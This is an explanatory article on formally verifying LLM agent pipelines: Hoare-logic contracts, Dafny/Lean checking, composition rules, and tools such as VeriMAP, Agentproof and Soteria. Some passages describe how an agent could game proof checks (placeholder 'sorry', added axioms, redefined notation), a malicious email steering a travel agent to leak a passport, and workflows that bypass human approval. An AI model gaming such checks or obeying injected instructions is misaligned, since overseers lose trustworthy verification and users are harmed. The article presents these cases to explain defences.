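# Formally verified orchestration of LLM agents: splitting a request into tasks and checking the results against specifications

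## How an agent pipeline turns a request into checked code

Formally verified orchestration is a way to build software with language models. A program splits a user's request into tasks, gives each task to a model, and accepts each result only if it meets a specification that a machine can check. The approach combines long-standing research on proving that programs meet their specifications with the recent practice of building coding systems from several models.

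An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a file editor, a compiler or a test runner. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. The orchestrator is the program, model or mixture of the two that splits the request, assigns the parts, and decides what to accept, retry or merge. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* draws its main distinction between workflows, where fixed code determines the next step, and agents, where the model does. The mixture matters because an engineer can analyse fixed code before it runs, but can mostly analyse a model's choices only after the model has made them.

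Agents now write code faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. After ten months, code changes per developer had roughly doubled and so had the load on each reviewer. Automated review covered more of the changes than human review did.

### One request, step by step

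Suppose a user types: "Combine the spring and autumn mailing lists, take out everyone who has unsubscribed, and give me one sorted file." A single agent should handle a job this small. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that, in tests, systems with several agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as one agent on an equivalent task. Splitting the work helps on bigger jobs, partly because a model can hold only so much text at once. Willison's *Subagents* put the usual limit at about a million tokens and said results were often better below 200,000. The mailing list stands in for those bigger jobs here because its parts are small enough to specify in full.

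The orchestrator first chooses the parts, which might be a function `load` that reads a file into a list of addresses, a function `combine` that joins two lists, a function `remove` that takes the unsubscribed addresses out of a list, and a short main program that calls the other three and writes the file. It also records which part needs which. The parts and their dependencies form the subtask graph, where each node is a part and an arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the result of the first. Here three arrows lead into the main program and none run between the functions, so three agents can write the functions at the same time. The graph must have no cycles, because two parts that each waited for the other would never start.

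How to split a request into tasks is a judgement call, and a bad split sets the work back. Anthropic advises against assigning code, tests and review to separate agents, because each handoff loses some of what the previous agent knew. It is safer to split the work between components that have a clean interface.

The next step is delegation. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that runs a complete loop of this kind. Its planner, a strong language model, gives every input and output a name and a format, and writes the instructions and checks for each part. Cheaper models then do the parts in an order consistent with the graph. If any check on a part fails, the coordinating program sends the work back with the error trace or an explanation of the failure, up to a default limit of three attempts. After that, the planner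 receives the record of what went wrong and writes a new plan, and execution restarts from the beginning. By default, the system reports failure after five unsuccessful rounds.

In VeriMAP, the model that does each part receives only its own instructions and the outputs of earlier parts, not the original request. This keeps each part small enough for a weaker model, but it also means that none of these models can detect a requirement that the planner dropped. If the plan for the mailing list leaves out `remove`, every remaining part can still pass its checks.

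Once the parts have passed, a coding orchestrator merges the files, compiles the result and usually runs a last round of tests on it. Code that passed in isolation can fail at this stage. Suppose `load` keeps capital letters in addresses, but the agent that wrote `combine` wrote it for lower-case addresses only. Each function passes its own tests, but the final file lists Ann@example.org and ann@example.org as two people.

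### Specifications and contracts

Nobody had written that assumption down. A specification is a precise statement of what a program or plan must do, in a form that a machine can check, and the specification of a single part is its contract. The contract states what the part may assume about its input (the precondition) and what it must deliver (the postcondition). For `combine`, which takes lists A and B, a contract could read:

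- Precondition P: A and B contain only lower-case addresses.
- Postcondition Q: the result is in alphabetical order; no two entries are the same apart from capitals; and an address is in the result exactly when it is in A or in B.

P excludes inputs for which no program could satisfy Q. If A held Ann@example.org and B held ann@example.org, for example, the last clause of Q would require both entries and the clause before it would forbid them. Q needs its last clause because without it, a function that always returns an empty list would meet the contract.

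The standard notation for such a claim is {P} f {Q}, where f is the piece of code. It means that if P is true when f starts, and f finishes, then Q is true when f finishes. Tony Hoare introduced the idea in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), using the form P{Q}R, where Q is the program, and gave rules for deriving such statements from a program's text.

The words "and f finishes" limit the claim to runs that end. Hoare's example divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y, and he proves that the quotient and remainder are correct for all non-negative whole numbers. That includes y = 0, where the program subtracts zero forever. The proof is still valid because a program that never finishes never returns a wrong result. Computer scientists call this kind of claim partial correctness, and they use total correctness for the stronger claim that f also always finishes.

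### What each kind of check establishes

An orchestrator can check a part against its contract, or against a looser description of the task, in several ways. Roughly from weakest to strongest:

- A model judge is a language model that reads the work and gives a verdict. Its approval establishes that one model, on one reading, found no fault that it counted as serious.
- Example tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A pass establishes that the code gave the right answer on those inputs.
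- Property-based tests generate many inputs automatically and check a general rule on each, such as "the output is in alphabetical order". A pass establishes that none of the generated inputs broke the rule.
- A runtime monitor inspects each action before the system carries it out and blocks those that break a rule. It establishes that the actions it let through obeyed the rules it enforces.
- Model checking explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach, including awkward timings such as two customers booking the last seat at once. It establishes that the property holds in every run of the model.
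- Proof derives the postcondition from the code and the precondition by logical steps. It establishes the contract for every input that meets the precondition, provided that the things the proof relies on are sound.

The order reflects how many possible runs a result covers, and it is only a rough guide to usefulness. A user can learn more from a thorough test suite than from a proof of a weak postcondition. A runtime monitor covers only the current run, but it does so even in situations nobody foresaw.

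*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, sorts checks on agents' plans by whether they happen before, during or after execution. Checking beforehand can stop an irreversible mistake, but it requires the complete plan. Checking during execution works for plans that the agent makes as it goes, but it cannot assess actions the agent has not yet chosen. Checking afterwards helps with audits but is too late to prevent harm.

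### Verifiers, solvers and proof assistants

A verifier is a program that accepts code only if it can prove that the code meets its specification. Research on agents often uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Verus does similar work for Rust, and Frama-C for C. In Dafny, the programmer or agent writes the precondition after `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`. The verifier then turns the code and these conditions into one large logical formula.

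A small function from a set of university course notes, *Lecture 25*, shows how. The function takes a whole number q, requires q > 3, and promises to return 3q. If q is less than 5 it returns 12; otherwise it computes 2q and adds q. Working backwards from the promise, through both branches, gives the formula

$$3 < q \;\Rightarrow\; \big[(q < 5 \Rightarrow 12 = 3q) \;\wedge\; (q \ge 5 \Rightarrow 2q + q = 3q)\big]$$

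where ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". The verifier passes this to an SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that searches for values that make a formula true and that understands arithmetic as well as pure logic. The verifier asks for the opposite of what it hopes for: is there any q that makes the formula false? The only whole number between 3 and 5 is 4, and 3 × 4 is 12, so the solver finds no such q, and its answer amounts to a proof for every permitted input. Relax the precondition to q > 2 and the solver finds q = 3, where the function returns 12 instead of 9.

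A third possible outcome is that the solver runs out of time. No program can settle every question of this kind. Even a program that verified once may fail or time out after a small edit, according to Dafny's documentation, because the names and order of definitions can influence the solver's search. A rejection may therefore mean that the code is wrong, that the contract is wrong, or that the solver needed a hint, so an orchestrator that treats every timeout as a bug will send back some correct code.

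Contracts also let the verifier work on one function at a time. Where the main program calls `combine`, Dafny must prove `combine`'s precondition and can then assume its postcondition. The mismatch over capital letters would show up here, because the proof of the call fails unless `load`'s postcondition guarantees lower-case addresses.

A proof assistant leaves more of the proof to the author and less to the solver. In Lean or Rocq, the two best-known proof assistants in program verification, a person or an agent writes the proof, usually with the help of automated commands called tactics. A small program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof. Bugs in Lean's tactics or mistakes by an unreliable agent don't endanger the result, because the kernel must still accept the proof. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that users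 need to trust only the kernel and can also export a proof and run it through other checkers.

That holds for honest mistakes, but not necessarily for an agent under pressure to get a proof accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, add a convenient axiom, or change what the theorem's notation means. For such cases, the reference recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem statement in a separate file, and the tool checks that the submission proves exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms. In an orchestrator, the agent that writes the proof should therefore not be able to edit the contract.

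### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to establish its claim. For a Lean proof about a program, this includes the kernel and its underlying logic. For a Dafny program, it includes the translation into formulas and the solver, as well as the compiler and the machine when the program is run. Hoare wrote in 1969 that a proof about a program applies to its execution only if the language's implementation satisfies the axioms used in the proof.

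*What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually explicit list of the assumptions behind the machine-checked proofs of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and some 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. On some processors they no longer need to assume that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool checks its output against the verified C code. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions first, since they are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof checker.

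In an agent pipeline, the trusted base also includes the script that runs the verifier and reads its result, and the sandbox that keeps agents away from that script.

### Three things that "verified" can refer to

Developers who call a pipeline verified may mean its plan and orchestrator. Their claims are then about process: the subtask graph has no cycles, no part merges before its checks pass, retries always end, and a login comes before any access to data. These claims can be true of a pipeline that still produces bad software, because an orchestrator proven to merge only work that passes its checks will merge wrong code whenever those checks are too weak to catch it.

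"Verified" can also describe the individual parts, meaning that {P} f {Q} holds for each function f. Dafny and Lean are well suited to proving this, and a proof covers every input that satisfies P. It doesn't show that the parts work together or that they are the right parts for the request.

Users presumably take the word to mean that the whole program does what they requested. Hoare considered this the most important property a program can have, but said proof can help only if someone can state the user's intentions rigorously. That is hard even for the one-sentence mailing list request. A careful specification would state that no address on the unsubscribed list appears in the output, and an agent could prove that the finished program meets it. But the user wrote "everyone", which refers to people rather than addresses, and a customer who unsubscribed from her work address will still get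 the next mailing if she is also on the autumn list under her home address.

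## What can be proved about a task that has been split

An assembled program can be wrong even when every agent's part meets its contract. Whether this can happen depends on how the contracts fit together, which an orchestrator can check before any agent writes code. The idea goes back to 1949, when Alan Turing proposed that programmers attach assertions to a program (Apt and Olderog, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, 2019). A checker could examine the assertions one at a time, and the correctness of the whole program would follow from them. Hoare's 1969 paper supplied rules for deriving that correctness from the assertions.

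### Rules for joining parts

Take two parts, f and g, where g starts when f has finished. Hoare's rule of composition is:

$$\frac{\{P\}\ f\ \{R\} \qquad \{R\}\ g\ \{Q\}}{\{P\}\ f;\,g\ \{Q\}}$$

Once someone has proved the statements above the line, the statement below it follows. The agent that writes f must establish the handover condition R, and the agent that writes g may rely on it.

Contracts for neighbouring parts will rarely have exactly the same R in the middle. The rule of consequence deals with the difference:

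$$\frac{P \Rightarrow P' \qquad \{P'\}\ f\ \{Q'\} \qquad Q' \Rightarrow Q}{\{P\}\ f\ \{Q\}}$$

A proven contract stays true if its precondition becomes stricter or its postcondition becomes looser. If f returns a list in alphabetical order without duplicates, and g requires only alphabetical order, then f's output satisfies g's precondition. The mailing list program failed because the postcondition "a list of addresses" does not imply the precondition "a list of lower-case addresses".

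Under these rules, a split is valid when the contracts of the parts together imply the contract of the whole. For f followed by g, the precondition of the whole must imply the precondition of f, the postcondition of f must imply the precondition of g, and the postcondition of g must imply the postcondition of the whole. Facts from earlier steps can help with the later implications, as the example below shows. None of these three implications involves any code, so a planner can have them checked before it delegates anything. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to mathematical proofs. Its system accepts a split only after Lean has verified that the smaller claims imply the larger one.

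Contracts also reduce the work of retrying a failed part. Hoare pointed out that replacing a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion is always valid. An orchestrator can therefore discard a failed part, or give it to a different model, without rechecking the parts that depend on it, unless the contract changes.

A suitable R always exists for a correct program if the specification language is rich enough. R can describe exactly the states in which f can finish when it starts from P. But that R depends on the code of f, and the planner has to write R before the code exists. If the planner makes R too strong, no agent can deliver f, and if it makes R too weak, the agent that writes g cannot finish its proof.

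### A worked example: clashes between bookings

Suppose a user asks for a program that will "report a clash between bookings" for a meeting room. A booking [s, e) runs from time s up to but not including time e. Two bookings clash if some moment lies in both, so [9,10) and [10,11) do not clash. In the list [9,12), [13,14), [10,11), the first and last entries clash between 10 and 11.

Comparing every pair would work, but for 10,000 bookings that is about 50 million comparisons. Comparing each booking only with the next one takes 9,999. On the list as it stands, though, this misses the clash, because neither [9,12) and [13,14) nor [13,14) and [10,11) overlap. Sorted by start time, the list becomes [9,12), [10,11), [13,14), and the very first comparison finds it. The planner therefore splits the job into `sort` and `scan`. Call the original list B and the sorted list S. The contracts are:

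- Whole program. Precondition P: every booking in B is non-empty, meaning s < e. Postcondition Q: the answer is "clash" exactly when two entries in B clash.
- `sort`. Precondition: P. Postcondition R: S is in order of start time, and S is a permutation of B, meaning that it has the same entries, each the same number of times.
- `scan`. Precondition: S is in order of start time and all its bookings are non-empty. Postcondition N: the answer is "clash" exactly when two neighbours in S clash.

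The handover works because R puts S in order and, since S has the same entries as B, P ensures that all of them are non-empty. The last implication, that P, R and N together imply Q, takes more effort to prove. One direction is easy, because if two neighbours in S clash, the same two entries are in B. The other direction needs a small theorem: in a list of non-empty bookings sorted by start time, if any two bookings clash, then some two neighbours clash.

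To prove it, number the bookings in order, so that $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n$, and suppose that bookings i and j clash, with i < j. Some moment lies in both, so booking j starts before booking i ends, which gives $s_j < e_i$. Now look at booking i + 1, the one directly after booking i. It starts no later than booking j does, so

$$s_i \;\le\; s_{i+1} \;\le\; s_j \;<\; e_i .$$

The moment $s_{i+1}$ therefore lies in booking i. It also lies in booking i + 1, because that booking is non-empty and so includes its starting moment. So the neighbouring bookings i and i + 1 clash.

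The proof uses the assumption that bookings are non-empty once, and the theorem fails without it. Suppose somebody enters a reminder as a booking of zero length, giving [9,12), [10,10), [11,13). The first and last bookings clash, but no two neighbours do, because the reminder between them overlaps neither. A planner that dropped P would therefore have an invalid split.

The agent that writes `scan` must do its own proof using a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after each round. Here the invariant is that the answer so far is "clash" exactly when one of the pairs compared so far clashes. When no pairs remain, the invariant is the same as N. The loop finishes because the number of remaining pairs falls by one in each round and cannot go below zero. The orchestrator needs only N to judge the split.

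If the contract for `sort` did not include "S is a permutation of B", an agent could submit a sorter that always returns the empty list. The sorter would pass because an empty list is in order, and the scanner would pass because it correctly reports that an empty list has no clashing neighbours. The whole program would then answer "no clash" for every list of bookings, including the one with a clash at 10. "In order" by itself is close to a vacuous specification, one so weak that wrong programs satisfy it.

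Checking the parts individually would not catch this, since both do what their contracts require. Checking the split does, because when B is the three bookings and S is empty, P, the weakened R and N are all true but Q is false. Apt and Olderog write that Foley and Hoare used the same two criteria when they proved the sorting program Quicksort correct in 1971, namely that the output is sorted and that it is a permutation of the input.

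If the contract were slightly looser, requiring only that S contain every booking in B and no others, a sorter could merge identical entries. Two people's bookings for [10,11) would then become one entry, and the double booking would go unreported.

### Shared state and frame conditions

The step from P, R and N to Q assumed that B and S were unchanged when `scan` finished, but the contract for `scan` doesn't require this. A scanner could delete every booking, report "no clash", and still satisfy N, because an empty list has no clashing neighbours.

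A frame condition closes this gap by listing everything that a part may change. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a contract for a C function that swaps two array entries. An `assigns` clause names those two entries, which guarantees to callers that the rest of the array stays the same. For `scan`, the list would contain only the answer. In general, if {P} f {Q} holds and F is a fact about things that f may not change, then {P and F} f {Q and F} holds too. Without such a rule, every contract would have to name every file and variable that stays the same.

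Frames matter more when agents' programs run in parallel. *Using Hoare logic in a process algebra setting* (2019) gives a rule for this case. From {P} f {Q} and {P′} g {Q′}, we can infer that running f and g in parallel takes "P and P′" to "Q and Q′". The rule requires the two premises to be disjoint, which roughly means that neither part changes anything that the other's code or contract mentions. Suppose two parts each add one booking to a shared counter that stands at 5. Each is correct when it runs alone, but if both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, and the counter ends at 6 instead of 7. Agents face the same problem when they edit the same files. Separate working copies keep them disjoint while they work, but merging combines their changes in shared files again.

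### Assume-guarantee reasoning and circular assumptions

Some parts can't be disjoint because they run together and keep exchanging data, so what each one does depends on how the others behave. Assume-guarantee reasoning includes that dependence in the contract. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines the claim ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ to mean that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A, that system also satisfies the guarantee G. Preconditions and postconditions are the special case where a part receives its input once and returns its result once.

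The safe way to combine such claims is in a chain. If M₁ guarantees G₁ with no assumption about M₂, and M₂ guarantees G₂ assuming G₁, then together they guarantee both G₁ and G₂. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) applies this style of reasoning across the functions of a C program. Agents propose contracts, and a model checker tests them. When the checker reports a failure that depends on unrealistic inputs, the system refines the contract and passes the change to the functions it affects.

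The reasoning becomes circular when M₁ assumes G₂ and M₂ assumes G₁. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two tiny processes to show that such reasoning is sometimes valid and sometimes not. One process keeps copying d into c, the other keeps copying c into d, and both variables start at 0. If the guarantees are "c is always 0" and "d is always 0", each process meets its guarantee as long as the other does, and both guarantees hold when the processes run together. If the guarantees are "c eventually equals 1" and "d eventually equals 1", each process again meets its guarantee as long as the other does, but neither guarantee holds when they run together, because both variables stay at 0.

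"Always 0" is a safety property, meaning that any violation must happen at a particular moment. One process would have to break its guarantee first, while the other was still keeping its own, and the first process's contract rules that out. "Eventually 1" can be violated without a failure at any particular moment, and Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission". Two agents that each agree to publish an interface once the other has published one can likewise both honour the agreement forever without publishing anything.

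Functions that call each other can form a circle as well. Suppose one agent writes `has_clash` as "not `is_free`", and another writes `is_free` as "not `has_clash`". Each function satisfies its contract if the other does. The standard rule for recursive functions accepts both, because it lets the proof of a function's body assume the contract being proved. The rule is sound only for partial correctness, which means that any answer returned is correct. Here the calls never end, so no answer is returned. To rule this out, the proof also needs a quantity that falls with every call and can't fall below zero. The problem can occur even if the orchestrator keeps cycles out of its subtask graph, because that graph gives the order of the work and the circle is between contracts.

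The unrestricted circular rule allows too much. If two components may do anything at all, and each assumes G and guarantees G, then both satisfy "if G, then G", but the system can still violate G. Any usable rule therefore needs a side condition. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) proves that if the side condition can be checked one component at a time, the rule will either accept some bad combinations or refuse some good ones. The proof needs a sufficiently rich set of possible properties, which ordinary properties of program runs provide. A side condition that looks at the components together can avoid this dilemma, but it requires work that the split was meant to avoid. A planner does better to choose parts whose contracts form a chain where it can, and to check the remaining circles as a single unit.

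### Why the agent need not be reliable

Nothing so far has required agents to be competent or honest. This approach comes from an older idea, proof-carrying code. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered an operating system that has to run a program from an untrusted source. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and the program's supplier must attach a formal proof that the program obeys it. The supplier may find the proof very hard to produce, but the operating system can check it quickly and mechanically.

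In *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the recipient itself uses the program and the policy to compute the formula that the proof must establish, so the supplier can't substitute an easier theorem. Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. The recipient has to trust only its own checker and the soundness of its policy.

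How much this achieves depends on the policy. Necula's main example is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires the routine to read only permitted memory and return an integer. It doesn't require the integer to be the sum, so a routine that always returned zero would also pass.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, extend the scheme from programs to an agent's individual actions. Every tool call must come with a proof that it keeps to an agreed contract, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the call. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent on a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros, requires hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, and later,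 prompted by a malicious email, tries to send the passport to a stranger. Both calls fail because the statements the agent would have to prove are false, so the Airlock does not have to detect the conflict of interest or the trick in the email. Their theorem covers every possible agent, including a hostile one. But the hotel ratings come from a language model, and the contract treats them as true, so the guarantee covers only the recorded rating, not the quality of the hotel.

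Suppose that with a check weaker than proof, 1% of accepted parts are wrong, independently of one another. The chance that 100 accepted parts are all correct is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With proofs and a valid split, adding parts does not weaken the guarantee in this way, because every part relies on the same checker. An unreliable agent still wastes time and money, and it may never produce an acceptable part.

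### What no checker can decide

A checker that accepts only correct work must also reject some correct work. This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. *Rice's Theorem*, a page of university course notes, states it for programs. Two programs are equivalent if they finish on the same inputs and give the same results. If equivalent programs always share a property, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Meeting a given contract is normally such a property.

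For the bookings task, we can take any program h and build a clash reporter that runs h, ignores the result, and then sorts and scans correctly. This reporter always gives the right answer if h finishes and never answers if h runs forever. A checker that could settle every question of total correctness could therefore settle whether any given program finishes, and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that. Partial correctness has the same limit, because a reporter that runs h and then answers "no clash" whatever the bookings are breaks the partial contract exactly when h finishes.

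Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. Rice added that there will be "special methods for particular functions", and an orchestrator can insist that agents write code they can prove correct and send back anything else. A checker can always determine whether a given proof is valid, but an agent may fail to find a proof for a correct program. For a few correct programs no proof exists, because no fixed set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic. Apt and Olderog explain that Hoare's rules are complete only in a relative sense. The rules suffice for simple programs with loops if the prover may use any true statement about the data and the specification language can express the intermediate conditions. In practice an agent will usually run out of time or budget long before it meets such a limit.

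### Assumptions that remain

A valid split with a proof for every part establishes the contract of the whole. That conclusion still depends on the following assumptions, which no proof about the parts can remove:

- The contract expresses what the user wanted. The contract for the bookings has no notion of a room, so if the office opens a second one, the proven program will report clashes between meetings in different rooms. Ciliberto and colleagues accept the same limit, since enforcing an agreement can't repair one that is wrong.
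- The precondition of the whole is true when the program runs. Lin and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on the preconditions of the entry functions, the ones that no other function in the program calls. If bookings come from a web form, something has to reject those of zero length.
- Agents have confirmed every assumed contract, meaning every provisional contract for an unfinished part on which other parts rely. If the budget runs out first, the results that depend on an unconfirmed contract are still conditional.
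- Nothing outside the contracts interferes. If a colleague adds a booking while `scan` is running, the answer describes a list that no longer exists. Where agents act through outside services, the model of each service also has to be accurate.
- The program stays within the limits of the machine. Hoare listed time, storage and the range of numbers as limits that can stop a program from finishing. He also noted that languages differ in what they do when a number grows too large: the program may stop, stay at the maximum, or wrap round to zero. A proof about ordinary whole numbers carries over only if the language behaves as its axioms state.
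- The trusted base is sound, and the code that runs is the code that passed. An agent that makes one last tidy-up after the final check has produced a program that nobody has proved anything about.

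## Proving properties of the plan and the orchestrator

We can prove properties of the orchestrator even though we can't prove in advance what a language model will write. To do this, we assume that each model call could return anything. We then describe the orchestrator as a state machine, which is a set of states and the steps between them. Where the next step depends on a model's output, the state machine has a step for each possible outcome. If a property holds along every path through the state machine, it holds for any model, however unreliable.

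An orchestrator might give an agent three attempts at a part, which is VeriMAP's default. Each attempt k has two states, write(k) and check(k), and a run can end in merged or abandoned, so there are eight states. The orchestrator moves from write(k) to check(k). A pass leads to merged, and a failure leads to write(k + 1), or to abandoned after the third attempt. A program can explore all eight states and confirm that only a pass leads to merged, that no outcome leaves the orchestrator stuck, and that every run ends within six steps.

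Suppose a developer decides that an attempt interrupted by a network error shouldn't count, and adds an arrow from write(k) back to itself. Tests will probably pass because network errors are rare, but a checker that treats every outcome as possible will report a run that follows the new arrow forever.

The six-step limit holds only if every model call returns. In the eight-state example, a time limit on each call would turn a missing reply into one more outcome with its own arrow. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) leaves missing replies to future work. It offers a language in which a developer describes all the messages between agents in one chart, and a translator derives each agent's program from the chart. The resulting programs can't deadlock, with each waiting for a message from another, even when a planning model writes the chart while the system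 is running.

None of this works if the model controls the loop. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes a model that has to fetch several web pages and then write a report. It may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth, or stop too early. A better model makes fewer of these errors, while an ordinary loop in code doesn't make them at all.

### Checking the workflow graph

Many agent frameworks already store the workflow as a graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and checks it for defects before the agent runs. In the paper's example, a developer adds a drafting step for non-urgent emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so those emails stop there without any error. Tests that use only urgent emails miss the fault, but a search of the graph finds the dead end and returns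 the path that leads to it.

Agentproof can also check that a workflow never uses a risky tool before a human has approved it. It removes every approval step from the graph and searches from the start of the workflow. If the search still reaches the tool, that route bypasses approval. For rules about timing, such as "anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it", Agentproof tracks the state of the rule alongside the position in the graph and explores all reachable combinations. The basic structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

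Xavier and colleagues tested this on 18 small workflows they wrote themselves, with typical mistakes included. Agentproof found that five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step. These figures don't measure how common such defects are in practice. The test did show one advantage over running the workflow, because the graph search found a missing review that ten random simulated runs had not exposed.

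The result also depends on how the developer labels steps and writes rules. In LangGraph, Agentproof recognises an approval step by the word "human" in the step's name. One of its sample policies is meant to make deployments subject to approval, but it requires an approval to follow each deployment, so a workflow that deploys first and asks for approval afterwards satisfies it.

Rules like these belong to temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. AgentVerify uses it similarly. According to Dantas and colleagues, the system places the model inside a finite-state machine, treats the model's answers as arbitrary, and checks the machine against temporal rules. It handles rules about memory, tool calls and human involvement separately, then combines the results. The survey rates the evidence for AgentVerify as at high risk of bias.

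*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving each model step a contract and using Lean to check that earlier steps establish everything a later step requires. Its proofs assume that a step whose precondition holds can produce a result that meets its postcondition, so they no longer treat the model's output as an arbitrary choice. They show that the workflow is coherent, but not that any particular run will succeed, because a step that can meet its postcondition may still fail to. Across five models, workflows that passed the check outperformed those that failed it by an average of 11.94% on hard software-engineering problems and questions about research papers. These were different workflows, so part of the gap may exist because those that passed were also better written in other ways.

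### Soteria: plans that Dafny can check

The systems above mostly check workflows that a developer fixed in advance. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) checks plans that a model writes for each new task. Its agents handle airline bookings, retail orders and office work rather than code, but the method would apply to any agent that acts through tools.

Soteria first needs specifications for each domain. Every tool gets a contract, and every company policy becomes a formula about the sequence of tool calls. One airline policy is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown part of it:

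$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{NoFlown}:\;\; c' \prec c \;\wedge\; c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \;\wedge\; c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

In words, every cancellation c must come after (≺) a call c′ that checked the flown status of the same reservation and returned "true", meaning that no flight has been flown. A language model drafted these formulas from the policy documents. The researchers then went through the policies clause by clause, corrected the drafts by hand and added what was missing. This took a few hours per domain and produced 98 formulas in total. They made further corrections and additions while auditing the results.

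For each task, a model writes a plan as a guarded transition system. This is a state machine in which each transition makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the plan can take it. Suppose a user asks to cancel reservation RES123, and the relevant policies are the one above and a rule that customers may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model proposes this plan:

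1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

The plan follows the 24-hour rule but leaves out the flown-status check. The airline's software would carry out the cancellation anyway, because it doesn't enforce the policy.

Soteria translates the plan into conditions for the Dafny verifier. For each state s, it builds a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known at that point. Each transition adds its guard and the postcondition of the tool it calls. The tool's result can be any value that satisfies this postcondition. Where several paths meet, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". Dafny then checks three properties.

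**Preconditions.** Whenever the plan calls a tool, the tool's precondition P must follow from what is known: Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P, where g is the guard.

**Progress.** Every state must be reachable in some run, and in each state at least one guard must be true: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The cancellation plan passes because every number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would get stuck on a booking made exactly 24 hours earlier. Soteria also rejects any plan that contains a cycle, so a plan that can always move forward must eventually end. This means a plan can't contain an open-ended loop such as "keep fixing the code until the tests pass".

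**Policy.** For the proof, Soteria keeps a log of the calls that the formulas mention, with their order, inputs and results. At every end state, Dafny must prove that the log satisfies all the policies. On the path where the plan cancels the reservation, the log contains a cancellation but no flown-status check, so the proof fails. Soteria reports the broken rule to the planning model, which can try again up to eight times. The corrected plan must add the missing check and refuse to cancel if it returns "false".

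A plan may also use a model for part of the reasoning, such as choosing flights with enough seats. The planner must state a condition that the model's answer has to meet. Dafny assumes the answer meets this condition, and Soteria tests it when the answer arrives. The plan stops if the model's failures reach a set limit.

Longer tasks reuse sub-plans for standard procedures. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the top-level plan calls a cancellation sub-plan and a refund sub-plan. Soteria verifies each sub-plan separately and uses only the sub-plans' contracts in the top-level proof, as Dafny does with functions. In a test on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. The planner produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. Without sub-plans, the same policy failures tended to persist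 across retries. The failures that remained with sub-plans were mostly syntax and compilation errors.

### Enforcing the rules while the agent acts

A verified plan protects a run only if the agent follows the plan, and the agent is a language model that may depart from it. Some plans also still fail verification after all retries, and Soteria then continues with the best partly verified plan.

For these reasons, a runtime monitor checks every tool call before it runs, testing whether adding the call to the record of earlier calls would break any policy. If the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it, the monitor finds no earlier flown-status check, blocks the cancellation and reports the missing call to the agent. Once that call returns "true", the monitor allows the cancellation. This needs no solver, because the monitor examines one actual run rather than all possible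 runs. The monitor also tests each result against the tool's postcondition. If a tool breaks its contract, Soteria stops the task, because the proof relied on that contract.

Soteria normally shows the agent the plan as guidance and lets it make other calls that break no rule. If the user also asks about a second reservation, the agent can look it up even though the plan doesn't mention it. A strict mode blocks everything outside a fully verified plan.

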